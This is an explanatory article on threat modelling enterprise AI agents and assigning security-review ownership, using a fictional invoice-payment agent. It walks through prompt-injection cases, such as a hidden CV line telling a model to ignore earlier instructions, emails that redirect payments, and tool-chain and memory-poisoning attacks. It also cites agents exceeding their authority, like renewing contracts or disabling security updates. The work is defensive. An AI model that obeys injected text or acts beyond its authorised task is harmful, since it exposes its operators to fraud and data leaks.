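# Threat modelling of AI agents in enterprises, and who owns the security review

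## What AI agents, threat modelling and security review are

Threat modelling means working out what a system does, what could go wrong with it, what people will do about that and whether that is enough. The resulting structured account is called a threat model. In a security review, reviewers examine the threat model and the system's controls and decide whether the system may go live. Companies now have to do both for AI agents, software in which a language model chooses and takes actions through tools to reach a goal.

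Suppose a company sets up an agent to handle supplier invoices. It connects the agent to five systems: the mailbox where invoices arrive, the file store that holds contracts, the supplier database, the payment system and the staff chat. A different team runs each system and has approved the agent's access to it. The mail team allowed the agent to read one mailbox. The database team allowed it to correct supplier records, because suppliers change their addresses and bank details. The payments team allowed transfers below a set amount to any supplier on record. Each decision is reasonable on its own. But anyone can write to the mailbox, and if the text of an email can steer the agent, a stranger may be able to have it change a supplier's bank account number and then collect a payment. None of the five teams approved that path or had the job of looking for it.

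The problem is older than agents. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues observed that often "threats materialize only when systems are joined to create larger systems", because joining them breaks assumptions that each part's builders relied on. Here the payments team assumed that whoever requests a transfer has checked that the invoice is genuine.

### How an agent works

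Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function, service or data source that the agent can call. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends the model its standing instructions, the task and a list of tools. The model returns text, which may include a request such as searching the mailbox for new invoices. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the harness feeds back in later tasks. Some can start other agents to do parts of a job, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States,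 Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The harness needs credentials, such as a password or an access token, to reach the company's systems. These largely determine what the agent can do, regardless of its instructions. An agent identity is an account and credentials that belong to the agent rather than to a person or a shared service. Without one, the payment system's log shows only that "accounts-service" made a transfer, and an investigator has to guess whether a clerk, a script or the agent initiated it.

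A chatbot can run on the same model as an agent, but it only produces text, and a person decides whether to act on it. The difference between an agent and fixed automation is less obvious. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that is processing invoices and finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewal helps the task and try to pay. If the supplier and the amount are both within its limits, every component permits the payment without any attacker being involved, even though nobody authorised the company to sign a contract.

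Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and tools. In the invoice case, the database team could run an MCP server, a program that lists the operations it offers. Any agent with permission to connect could then read the list and call those operations. MCP is very widely used. On 28 July 2026, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

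A standard plug also makes it easy to add a connection without telling anyone. A shadow agent is one that runs in a company without the knowledge or approval of the people who should review it. One countermeasure is a tool registry, a maintained list of approved tools, who owns them, what they can do and which agents may use them. The registry should record what each tool can do because, as OpenAI points out, approving a familiar service does not mean approving every action it offers. For example, searching tickets carries different risks from administering the ticket system.

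### How access goes wrong

In 1974 the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer set out the principle of least privilege: every program and every privileged user should work with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". A calendar assistant breaks this principle if it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its permissions on their behalf, even though it has a good reason to hold each of them. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging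 output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler drew authority from both its own permission and the user's, and had no way to keep them apart.

The invoice agent is in a similar position because it has authority to pay on the company's behalf and also reads text written by strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on. The attacker then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted account took every action.

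Prompt injection confuses such a deputy with plain language. An attacker places text in the agent's input that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because he thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, so developers have no such separation to enforce. David C calls language models "inherently confusable"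 and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection.

He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the invoice agent could not pay anyone after reading a supplier's email, since suppliers have no right to move the company's money. That would block the attack, but it would also block much of the work the company wanted the agent to do.

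It is hard to say how common such attacks are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the August 2026 list of top risks from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation. It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. On the same list, "excessive agency", which covers giving a model too many functions, permissions or freedoms, rose from sixth place to third.

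### Threat modelling

Most of the many threat modelling methods now fit four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains his wording of each question.

The first question is "What are we working on?" Shostack avoids the word "building" because it invites a team to re-analyse everything it has ever finished. The word "we" matters because he thinks each team is best placed to deal with threats to its own part. The people who make a mobile app should model the app, and the people who run its servers should model the servers. Ideally, they would then collaborate to find the threats to the whole system. The invoice agent shows what happens when they don't. But Shostack is wary of having analysts take in larger and larger views of a system,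 because the people doing the work can then act on a smaller share of what the analysts find.

The question "What can go wrong?" avoids the word "threat" so that executives and engineers can answer it without arguing over terminology. "What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers: reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it, for instance to an insurer. Shostack does not count the repairs themselves as threat modelling, just as bug fixes don't count towards the cost of testing.

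The last question is "Did we do a good job?" In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a group of practitioners asks for a "good enough" job instead. Shostack accepts that this suits beginners but finds it hard to say what "good enough" would mean in the long run. Hernan and colleagues conceded that there were no well-established ways to measure a threat model's quality. If so, the answer to the last question depends heavily on who judges the work.

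Teams often draw a data-flow diagram of the system they are working on. Circles stand for processes (running programs), pairs of parallel lines for data stores, arrows for data flows, and rectangles for "interactors", the people and outside services at the edges. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. One such line runs between the agent and the payment system. Hernan and colleagues advise caution about drawing both sides of a boundary in detail at once. In their worked example they reduce the far side to outside parties, because an attacker doesn't have to use the company's software or follow its protocols. The payments team would likewise draw the agent as an outside party sending requests, though a complete model also needs the view from the agent's side.

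STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, is the best-known aid for finding what can go wrong. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) presented it in *The threats to our products* as a model for all Microsoft product teams to use at the design stage. The meanings below follow Microsoft's current definitions, and the examples come from the invoice agent.

| Category | Meaning | Property at stake | Example |
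|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity | Authentication | A thief submits payments with the agent's stolen token |
| Tampering | Changing data maliciously | Integrity | An insider edits a supplier's bank details before the agent reads them |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Non-repudiation | A clerk tells the agent to pay, then denies it, and the log shows only a shared account |
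| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | Confidentiality | The agent posts confidential contract terms in a chat channel open to all staff |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to valid users | Availability | Thousands of fake invoices keep the agent busy while real ones go unpaid |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Authorization | Hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to approve a payment for its sender |

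Analysts apply the categories to each element of a diagram in turn. In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, a process faces all six threats; data stores and data flows face tampering, disclosure and denial of service; and interactors face spoofing and repudiation. A diagram might show the agent as one process, its memory as one store, the five connected systems as interactors, and a flow in each direction between the agent and each system. That gives 6 + 3 + 10 + 30 = 49 questions, not counting any about the supplier. Teams don't give all of them equal time, because the most exposed flows deserve the most effort. It is disputed whether six categories devised in 1999 cover everything an agent can do.

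Two more terms help rank the answers. A consequential action is one that is costly, regulated or hard to reverse, such as a payment or an external message. An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still do with all enforced controls in place. If a person must approve each email before the agent sends it, the blast radius shrinks, but the agent has still read the records it used to write the draft.

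### From design document to launch

Security reviews vary between large companies, but they usually run roughly as follows. A product team writes a design document describing the system's purpose, the data it handles and the other systems it connects to. A questionnaire is used to sort proposals by risk, and low-risk ones may need only a checklist. For the rest, a security engineer and the developers draw the diagram and go through the threats. Identity staff join to discuss accounts and permissions, as do privacy lawyers if there is personal data and procurement staff if there is an outside supplier. Serious findings become tickets in the developers' queue. The developers fix what they can and testers check the fixes, sometimes with penetration testers, whom the company pays to attack the system. Before launch, the security engineer reports what is still open, and a manager or launch board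 approves, delays or refuses the launch. Someone signs to accept responsibility for any known fault that remains.

Developers have a large part in threat modelling by design. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) described the company's method as usable by non-experts. In 2006, a commenter on a Microsoft blog wrote that someone who really understands security must review the threat model but need not write it.

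Approval covers the system as it was on the day it was approved. A re-review trigger is a change, such as a new tool or wider access, that requires the company to repeat the review. The Norwegian energy company Equinor, in its *Getting Started* advice to its own developers, recommends threat modelling "early and often".

### Five jobs within ownership

When people say that a team "owns" the security review, they may mean any of five jobs.

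Producing a threat model means diagramming the system, finding the threats and writing them down. This takes knowledge of the system as much as knowledge of attacks. The decision to approve launch is made at a single point in time, and whoever makes it needs the authority to refuse.

Accepting the remaining risk is a separate act, though it often happens with the same signature. David C tells security teams and "those owning the risk" that some danger of prompt injection will always remain. The risk owner is the person with authority to accept the risk that remains after the company has applied its controls. For example, a head of finance can decide that a possible loss is worth the hours saved, while a security engineer can estimate the loss but usually has no authority to accept it.

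Whoever can change the faulty part is responsible for fixing it. The invoice agent's developers can rewrite its instructions, but only the database team can withdraw its permission to edit bank details, and only the payments team can require a second approval when an account number has changed.

Shutting down an AI agent may take more than one team. OpenAI separates stopping an agent from revoking its access. If responders only end the task, a token that another service already holds may keep working, and if they only revoke the credential, work already under way continues.

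Many companies also name an agent owner, who is accountable for one agent's purpose, access and retirement. Naming an owner does not determine who does the five jobs. The owner of the invoice agent might do the analysis and arrange the fixes but have no authority to accept a loss or shut off the payment system. Disagreements over who should own the review are largely about which of these jobs the same person or team should do. One question is whether the people who build an agent may also approve it, and another is whether a security team that can refuse a launch should also be accountable for the risk when it approves one.

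## A worked threat model of one agent and the owners it needs

Suppose the company now makes a full threat model of its invoice agent. The company, the agent and their figures are fictional. Four of the agent's five connections are the same as before. Outgoing email has replaced the fifth, the staff chat, because the agent now has to write to suppliers whose invoices lack a purchase order number.

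Most of the method comes from OpenAI's August 2026 guide for heads of corporate security. The analyst traces untrusted text from where it enters the system to the most harmful action it could lead to, and looks for a barrier along the way that would hold even if the agent were mistaken or steered by an attacker. The method works for any supplier's product, though OpenAI sells agents and holds that whoever deploys one remains responsible for the outcome, so it is not neutral on that question.

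### The task, the inputs and the permissions

The company first writes down the authorised task, narrowly enough that someone could later tell whether a given action was part of it. The agent pays invoices that come from suppliers on record and match an approved purchase order, keeps suppliers' contact and bank details up to date, and writes to suppliers when an invoice is incomplete. Anything else is outside the task, including adding a new supplier or renewing a subscription.

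Next, the analyst lists everything the model will read and who can write to it.

| Input | Who can write to it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier inbox | Anyone with an email address | Not at all |
| Document store | Staff, who also save files that suppliers wrote | As far as the author of each file |
| Supplier records | Database staff and the agent itself | Fully only for fields the agent cannot edit |
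| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever runs the tool, and whoever wrote the data it returns | As far as the less trusted of the two |
| The agent's memory | The agent, from whatever it has read | As far as the least trusted thing it has read |
| Instructions from accounts staff | Named employees | As far as that employee's own authority goes |

The supplier records can contain text written by strangers, because the agent copies details into them from emails without marking the source. This is easy to miss because the records look like trusted internal data. The document store has the same problem whenever a buyer saves a supplier's quotation there. An attacker can also corrupt the agent's memory more gradually. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to agent threats from the security foundation OWASP, describes an attacker who keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent expense claims until the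 agent handling them, which flagged them at first, starts to approve them as normal. Tool descriptions are on the list because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

The analyst then lists the agent's credentials and what each one permits. The agent can read the entire supplier inbox and document store, edit any field of an existing supplier record, and email anyone from the company's accounts address. The payment system lets it make up to 40 transfers a day, of up to €5,000 each, to any supplier on record. Some of this access is broader than the task requires. For example, the agent has no use for employment contracts, but it can read them because they are in the same document store, and whoever set up the connection found it easier to grant access to the whole store than to select folders.

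OpenAI defines an agent's reachable surface as the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The invoice agent's destinations include every email address.

### From a stranger's email to a payment

The worst path is still the redirected payment. A thief emails in a real supplier's name to say it has changed banks, the agent updates the record, and its payment for the next genuine invoice goes to the thief. The thief may not even need prompt injection, because the company's own first step made keeping bank details up to date part of the agent's authorised task.

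Security researchers have demonstrated similar attacks. Fortune (2024) reported that Michael Bargury had shown how an attacker could email false bank details to a company and have Microsoft's Copilot assistant pass them on when an employee looked up a supplier's account. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has since added a case study in which an outsider plants a fraudulent answer to such a query. According to Zenity Labs, a security research group that worked with ATLAS, the attacker does not have to take over anyone's account. In both cases an employee still had to make the transfer and might have noticed something odd, whereas the invoice agent makes the transfer itself.

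Criminals already steal money this way without AI. In business email compromise, they hijack or imitate a business mailbox to divert payments. It caused $3 billion of the losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) for 2025, second only to investment fraud.

Other paths lead to different harms. A supplier on record, or someone who controls its mailbox, can send an invoice for goods that never arrived or send a genuine invoice twice. Hidden text in an email can lead the agent to look up a competitor's contract and reply with the prices. It could also make the agent tell every supplier, from the company's real address, that the company has changed banks and that refunds should go to a different account. If the text is in a quotation that a buyer saved to the document store, an inbox filter won't catch it. The agent can also do damage without an attacker, for instance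 by repeating a payment that the payment system was slow to confirm.

### Why approving tools one at a time fails

Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, describes how reviewers can miss an attack when they apply STRIDE to an office assistant one component at a time. The mailbox requires authentication, the search component filters what it retrieves, outsiders cannot reach the model's settings, and every tool checks permissions. Each component passes, but an attacker can still send an email that influences a search, which influences the agent's plan, which leads to a tool call that leaks data. Schneider, who reviews such systems professionally, considers EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot, an example of this problem. He thinks reviewers would have caught it if they had applied STRIDE to the attack path.

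The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of connections. *n* connections make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five make 10 and ten make 45. Groups of three matter too, because the redirected payment needs the inbox, the supplier records and the payment system together. Five connections make 10 such groups, and ten make 120. A company that approves the invoice agent's five connections separately has therefore made five decisions about a system with at least 20 combinations.

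*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such chains in published MCP servers. Its simplest example is a server with two tools. One runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deleting files. The other writes text to a file. An attacker uses the writing tool to save the forbidden command in a file and then has the other tool run the file. Neither tool's code refers to the other, so conventional code analysis finds no link between them. They are linked only when a model or a user calls one after the other.

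The researchers analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and found 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) were chains of tools. Most of these reports are unconfirmed, so 31% is not the share of real vulnerabilities that involve chains. In a sample that analysts checked by hand, 19 of 20 reported chains worked. When the analysts ran the last tool of each working chain without the earlier steps, the harmful effect never occurred, so a reviewer who tested that tool alone would have had no reason to reject it.

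Twenty chains is a small sample, and Zha and colleagues looked only for chains within one server. The invoice agent's connections probably run on five servers, so *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) is more relevant because it covers attacks that combine tools from different servers. It confirmed that 1,062 tools, 8.7% of those examined, had at least one capability that an attacker could use in a chain. Two tools could supply every step by themselves.

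Examining parts separately is still useful. OpenAI recommends starting with single components because they are easier to model than a broad system, but it also wants tests of combinations to be "first-class security tests". Its example is an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company.

### Two quick tests of a combination

Nobody can study 45 pairs and 120 groups of three with equal care, so practitioners use rules of thumb to find the dangerous ones. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three through the contracts, the inbox and outgoing email, respectively.

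The test is quick because it requires no judgement about how well the model resists manipulation. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". He argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the combination. This is hard because almost anything can serve as external communication, including loading an image from a web address or showing a link that someone clicks. The invoice agent could probably put a few stolen figures in the reference line of a bank transfer.

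The trifecta covers only data theft. If the company removed the agent's access to the contracts and all other private data, the agent would pass the trifecta test but could still pay a thief. Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers* and credits Meta with closing it.

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

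- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes editing a record or making a payment. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

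The invoice agent has all three properties, so the company has to give one up. It could drop A by accepting email only from known suppliers, but this fails if a thief takes over a supplier's mailbox. Dropping B would limit the agent to test data and leave it unable to pay anyone. The practical choice is to restrict C by having the agent prepare the riskier actions and a person approve them.

A developer might try to avoid the approval by splitting the work between two sessions. The first reads the email and writes the invoice details to a queue, and a fresh session reads the queue and makes the payment. If a reviewer counts the queue as internal data, the paying session has only B and C and seems to comply, even though the queue contains the thief's account number. The rule therefore works only if reviewers keep treating data as untrustworthy after the agent copies it elsewhere. Meta advises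 concentrating on breaking the whole path from A through B to C, and a reviewer who did so would catch this workaround.

Willison also objected that Meta's original diagram labelled each combination of two properties "safe", although untrusted input plus the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a Meta researcher, replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B could change things only somewhere harmless, such as a sealed test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Much therefore depends on what a reviewer counts as sensitive. For example, a reviewer might not count a list of suppliers' telephone numbers, even though staff may rely on it to check whether a change of bank details is genuine.

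Meta also says that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule therefore does not protect against the unwanted subscription renewal, since an agent that read only trusted documents would comply with the rule and could still renew the contract.

### An independent control on each path

A control is independent if it does not rely on the agent's judgement. An instruction to the model never to trust emailed bank details is not independent, because the attacker's text reaches the same model and may override it. A second model that reviews the agent's plans can help, but OpenAI considers such checks advisory and warns against relying on them alone where an effect must never happen automatically. It recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect. For example, a limit on payments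 belongs in the payment system rather than in the agent's harness.

To guard against the redirected payment, the company decides that the supplier database will hold any new bank details from the agent until a member of staff approves them. Whether this works depends on how the approver checks them. TrendAI's *How AiTM Phishing Bypassed MFA to Hijack a Microsoft 365 Mailbox* describes a real fraud, with no AI agent involved, that shows how the check can fail. A thief hijacked a finance employee's email session and wrote to the company's shared accounts-payable mailbox, posing as a supplier. The first message listed about 20 genuine unpaid invoices. Later the thief asked to switch from cheques to bank transfers. Staff followed the standard procedure by requesting an authorisation form and a tax form, and the thief supplied both. After three weeks and 11 email exchanges, the company had changed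 its records so that the supplier's payments would go to the thief. The thief also posed as a senior colleague who had already verified other changes.

The staff did check, but all the evidence they checked came from the thief. TrendAI, the security company that investigated, recommends two approvers and a call to a trusted telephone number already on file. But the invoice agent can edit that number, so a thief could change it first, change the bank account a month later, and then answer the call. The database must protect the contact number as strictly as the bank details. It must also stop the agent from creating new supplier records, because a control that applied only to changes would not cover them.

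An attacker can also wear approvers down. OWASP describes an attack in which injected text generates thousands of minor approval requests, until reviewers approve a large fraudulent one among them. If about six suppliers change banks in a normal month, the company can close the queue automatically when 20 requests arrive in a day and have someone investigate.

Banks provide a partial external check. Since 9 October 2025, they have had to offer a free service for euro transfers that compares the payee's name with the account number, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). A mismatch does not stop the transfer. The payer decides whether to continue, and if they do, the money goes to the account number they gave. The service is optional for business customers who send payments in bulk files, so the payments team would have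 to turn it on. The team would also have to make a mismatch block the payment, because otherwise the agent would decide whether to continue.

The remaining paths need different barriers. While handling an invoice, the agent should be able to open only that supplier's documents, so that it cannot reveal a competitor's prices. This follows the rule of thumb David C passed on, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is reading. Restricting outgoing email to addresses on record would help against messages to strangers, but the person asking for the prices may well be a supplier on record. Fixed templates would keep an attacker's wording out of emails to suppliers. To guard against duplicate and invented invoices, the payment system can require an approved purchase order that no earlier payment has used up.

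### How much money the agent could lose

Besides the reachable surface, OpenAI uses two other concepts. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with controls in place. It includes a leaked contract, even though nobody can put an exact price on the leak. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision, so it depends heavily on how long the agent can run without one.

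OpenAI gives no formula for either, but payments are easy to calculate. In the company's first design, the agent can make 40 payments a day of up to €5,000 each, and accounts staff reconcile the payments at the end of every day:

€5,000 × 40 payments × 1 day = €200,000

The company's exposure is €200,000, 40 times the €5,000 limit the payments team approved, because nobody makes another decision until the evening. The team may still think of its limit as €5,000. If staff reconciled once a week and the agent worked every day, the exposure would be €1.4 million.

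Losses would be limited to €200,000 only if reconciliation revealed the fraud. Staff usually compare payments with invoices and supplier records, and these all match if the agent has already put the thief's account number in the supplier record. The first warning might then be a reminder from the real supplier, sent to the inbox that the agent reads. In the TrendAI case, the thief set up mailbox rules that archived such reminders before staff saw them. If the invoice agent overlooked them for 20 working days, losses could reach €4 million within its limits. Reconciliation is an independent check only if staff compare the payments with something the agent cannot alter, such as a separate log of changed bank details.

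Independent approval of changed bank details stops the agent from sending money to an account chosen by a stranger. It does not reduce the €200,000 at risk, because the agent can still make 40 payments a day to suppliers on record for false or duplicate invoices. Those losses are less alarming, since the recipients are known companies and the money is often recoverable. But some remain serious, for instance if a supplier was fraudulent from the start or if an approver called the right number and spoke to a dishonest employee.

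The company can reduce the sum itself by allowing fewer automatic payments. If it rarely needs more than 15 a day, a daily limit of 15 brings the sum down to €75,000. Requiring an unused purchase order for each payment can reduce it further, because the agent then cannot spend more than the value of the open orders. Neither measure addresses leaked contracts.

### Testing and re-review

Counting how many known attacks the agent resists is a poor way to test its controls. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper whose 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of them, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers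 in a prize competition defeated all 12. Models have improved since then, but results from a fixed set of attacks are still weak evidence of how the controls would hold up against an attacker who keeps trying.

The company can avoid this problem by testing what happens after an attack on the agent succeeds. Testers use the agent's credentials, without involving the model, to send the supplier database a request to change a bank account. If the database accepts the change, the control exists only in the agent's instructions. Testers also try a 41st payment, a payment of €5,001, a new telephone number and a second payment against the same purchase order. After these tests, they hide instructions in ordinary-looking invoices to find out whether the whole system behaves as the separate results suggest. They record both what the agent attempted and what changed, because an attempt that the database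 blocked shows that the control worked.

Schneider suggests asking, for each control, what would happen if someone misconfigured it or if the attacker knew about it. An attacker who knew about the call-back might first try to take over the supplier's telephone number.

Finally, the company lists the changes that would require a new review. These include higher payment limits, less frequent reconciliation, access to more folders and the connection of a sixth system, which would add five pairs of systems and ten groups of three. An update to the supplier database could also add an operation that nobody has reviewed. OpenAI recommends keeping new operations unavailable until the appropriate owner has examined them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a less visible change, in which other agents gradually come to rely on a procurement agent's output without checking it. If a forecasting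 agent began to treat the invoice agent's records as verified, the company would need to repeat the review even though the invoice agent had not changed.

### Who can apply each control

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to state in their policies who owns the risks from agents. The fictional company's policy would have to cover at least the following threats. The last column names the person with authority over the losses that could still occur.

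| Threat | Control | Team able to apply it | Person able to accept what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent records a thief's bank account and pays it | Hold changes to bank and telephone details until two people approve them after a call-back | Supplier database team | Head of finance |
| The agent pays a false or duplicate invoice | Require an unused purchase order; limit the size and number of payments | Payments team | Head of finance |
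| The agent commits the company to a new contract | Refuse payments for anything without an approved order | Payments team | Head of procurement |
| The agent reveals one supplier's prices to another | Open only the documents of the supplier whose invoice it is handling | Document store team | Head of procurement |
| The agent sends an attacker's message in the company's name | Allow only fixed templates and addresses on record | Mail team | Head of finance |
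| A thief steals the agent's credentials | Issue short-lived credentials that work only from the agent's own server | Identity team | Head of IT |
| Text from one invoice affects later ones through memory | Clear the memory after each invoice | The agent's developers | Head of finance |
| A flood of requests leads staff to approve a fraudulent one | Close the queue at a set number and investigate | Accounts-payable team | Head of finance |

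Seven teams appear in the third column, and none can apply more than two of the eight controls. The agent's developers, who know the agent best, can apply only one. The head of finance can accept five of the remaining risks but has no authority over leaked contract prices or a stolen credential. The company's security team is not in the table. It could find all of these threats and test every control, but it runs none of the systems that need the controls.

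## The case for the existing security team

Security teams normally review systems they don't run. At a large company, for example, security engineers review payroll software without running payroll. They work for the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting the company's systems and data. People who want the CISO's team to own the review of agents argue that an agent is one more piece of software and should go through the company's existing process. The team can ask the operators of the supplier database for proof that the database holds changed bank details without operating it themselves. The team is also under less pressure to launch the agent than the people who want it.

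### The joint guidance of May 2026

The main official support for this view is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories.

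| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job requires, or someone steals its identity | An email assistant can write to any inbox |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on them after an attacker takes over one of its components |
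| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways its developers did not intend | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Failures spread through connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents invent results, and other agents accept them as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents approve a payment together, and scattered logs hide which one made the mistake |

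Security teams already deal with excessive access and insecure set-up every day. The uptime example is less familiar because there is no intruder to look for.

The agencies oppose treating AI security as "a separate or standalone discipline". They reason that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT because they run on ordinary software and hardware and communicate over ordinary networks. AI risks also become harder to distinguish from other risks as organisations build AI into more of their processes. Established frameworks already cover access management, monitoring and incident response, which the agencies consider especially important for agents because their autonomy can amplify conventional risks. In the invoice example, permission to edit any field of a supplier record was already too broad when only clerks had it, but it became much more dangerous once it was given to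 an agent that a stranger's email could steer.

The guidance ends with a list of prerequisites for introducing agents. Almost all are standard security practice, such as strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, checks on suppliers' components and rehearsed incident response. A team that already does these things has fewer prerequisites left to meet.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not say that the CISO should approve agents. A company could follow all their advice on risk ownership and still give someone else the final decision. The agencies also concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that current threat catalogues may miss some attacks on agents. They consider component-by-component analysis insufficient, so they recommend system-theoretic methods.

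The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be reduced or dropped instead of automated. Taken literally, the low-risk advice rules out the invoice agent, which moves money and reads contracts, but the company could keep an agent that sorts invoices and drafts replies. However, the same document recommends human approval, on top of agreement among several agents, for high-stakes actions, which an organisation following the low-risk advice would never need. The agencies also acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. The low-risk advice is probably most useful as a default, so that whoever wants a riskier agent has to justify it.

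### Security leaders who make the case

In Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026), deputy CISO Yonatan Zunger tells other CISOs that AI is software and that its basic security concerns, such as data leakage and access, are the ones they already handle. He wants each agent to have a distinct identity under the usual access rules, and a conventional, non-AI mechanism to make every access decision. Zunger accepts that AI confuses data with instructions far more than people do. He is therefore arguing that known controls can limit what an agent does when it makes this mistake, even though they cannot prevent the mistake.

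The worked threat model supports the case for the existing security team. Of its eight controls, probably only clearing the agent's memory would be new to an engineer who had never secured an agent. Payment limits, second approvals and short-lived credentials long predate AI agents.

Vasu Jakkal, also of Microsoft, told CRN that the company's products apply "tried-and-tested security controls" to agents (*Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls*). Microsoft sells those controls, so it benefits if customers extend their existing security systems. But SecurityWeek reports support for the idea from AI experts and industry leaders at a cybersecurity investors' conference, who concluded that organisations should treat AI as an identity to manage within established security. The alternative, a separate set of tools for AI, adds dashboards and splits up the information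 defenders need.

Security Magazine quotes Randolph Barr, CISO of Cequence Security, on research that found 94% confidence, though only 33% of agents had least-privilege access. Barr thinks such confidence usually reflects compliance rather than security. Supporters of the existing process can say that this gap is a failure to apply a known principle and doesn't call for a new one. But it's fair to ask why security teams that have known the principle for decades would start enforcing it now.

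A single review process also makes it easier to hold agents to the same standard. Suppose the sales department builds an agent that updates customer and supplier phone numbers. If sales and finance each review their own agents, sales may see a wrong number as a nuisance, while finance relies on that number to confirm a change of bank account. A team that reviews both departments' agents is more likely to notice the conflict.

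Incident response is another reason to choose the security team. When an alert arrives, the team's responders need to know which credentials the agent holds and which systems would still accept them, and the threat model should contain this information. Cooper, who works for a risk-management company and is not a CISO, observes in *The new AI risk problem no one leader fully owns* that companies turn to CISOs because their teams already work where technology risk, governance and incident response meet. Constellation Research's *The Unsung Heroes of the AI Paradigm Shift* argues that the CISO's team should be able to stop a deployment if it cannot reliably identify the agent, if the agent's privileges exceed what was approved, or if nobody can observe or reverse its actions. The block would last until someone fixed the exposure or explicitly accepted it.

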